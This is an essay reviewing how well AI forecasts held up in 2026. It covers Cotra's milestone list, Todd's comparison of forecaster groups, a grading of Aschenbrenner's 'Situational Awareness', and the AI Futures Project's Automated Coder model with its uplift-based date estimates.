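By early March she already thought the time horizon forecast looked too low. In August, five months early, she scored the ten tasks on Planned Obsolescence (2026) and left much of the checking to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Claude models had finished two Pokémon games, and July's perfect scores at the Olympiad had confirmed the Olympiad forecast too. Nobody had come close to having an AI plan a wedding, and the two assistants disagreed about whether an AI could yet organise a child's birthday party.

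The mathematics paper was hard to score. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that formal checkers accepted, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper alone. She counted the forecast as beaten in spirit. Overall, she thought the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that her list may have favoured tasks that are easy to specify, which are also easier for AI.

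AI progress in 2026 was thus faster than Cotra had forecast and slower than *AI 2027* had. In January she also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of AI that beats the top human experts in every field. By early December no company had reported either. Bio Anchors had given transformative AI about an 8% chance before 2030. That is a different event, but her near-term forecasts had plainly moved a long way from the model's.

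### Who was too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. Benjamin Todd co-founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, and in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

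The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize-class problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. In August 2025 he had forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025, as the AI Digest survey had predicted, and 94% by September 2026.

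He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, that rise is as large as one from 10% to 20%, and the score can climb quickly from there.

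Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but his evidence for its overall pace is its authors' own range of 70% to 90%, so he does not confirm it independently. He also compares revenue, which the scenario underestimated even though it predicted an explosion of AI ability. It has the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

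Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. The common error was in forecasting the technology and the revenue of the companies selling it.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It predicts AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and an arms race between the United States and China. It extends trends in effective compute much as Kokotajlo did, but in an argument rather than a story.

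*How did Leo do* (2026) graded Aschenbrenner's essay in March 2026, using Claude for most of the analysis and Gemini to look for mistakes. The clearest miss was revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion. A commenter objected that the forecast was within a factor of two with months to go. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, but the forecast was wrong if Aschenbrenner meant a single company.

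Another commenter had built a website that continuously grades the essay, and so had an interest in promoting the site. It listed three predictions as on track (capabilities, the growth of effective compute, and spending), one as wrong and two as open. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, when freely available Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones. The commenter later wondered whether "wrong" was too harsh, since some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the outputs of American ones.

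The arms race was the most disputed part. One reader saw no sign of it. Another thought that Chinese companies had become far more competitive than they were in 2024, but that the Chinese state was doing little to help them race and was even delaying imports of Nvidia chips. *AI 2027* made a similar forecast about China a year later and missed in a similar way. The two scenarios are not independent, since both came from former OpenAI researchers who shared many assumptions, so their successes on computing power and capabilities partly reflect the same insight.

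### Stories and models in one office

The AI Futures Project now uses both scenarios and quantitative models. It released a new scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", in July 2026 and updated its numerical forecasts five weeks later. The forecasts come from the AI Futures Model, which the group introduced in December 2025. The model combines the approach of Bio Anchors with the feedback loop in Davidson's model.

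Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether the trend will bend upwards. In August 2026 the group added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

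An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simple version of the uplift method subtracts 1 from the uplift and assumes that the result doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028.

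| Current uplift | Doubling time | Months needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 (average in a survey of Anthropic staff) | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

The 3.5-month doubling time rests on shaky survey data. Anthropic employees reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. The earlier survey covered only the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and employees of an AI company may well overstate how much its product helps them. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate partly because two researchers he respects, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, thought the staff figures implied growth that was too fast.

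The time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and each method relies on the same projection of effective compute. They admit that they may have leaned unconsciously towards values that confirmed their views, though they tried to choose the values before looking at the results. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about Bio Anchors, and it also applies to the new model.

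The forecasts also rely openly on judgment. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New METR data explain part of the change, but Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland also adjusts the model's output. The model behind *AI 2027* had put a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to have flaws he couldn't see. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to right.

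Kokotajlo's method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then stretch or shrink the remaining schedule to match the measured pace. If events move at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. He based his August forecast on the model, then moved it one month earlier to account for the scenario.

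Since August, the group has also based its dates on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, without delays such as government action. This makes the forecasts easier to reason about but harder to score, because if governments do slow AI down, a late arrival will no longer be clear evidence that the forecasts were wrong.
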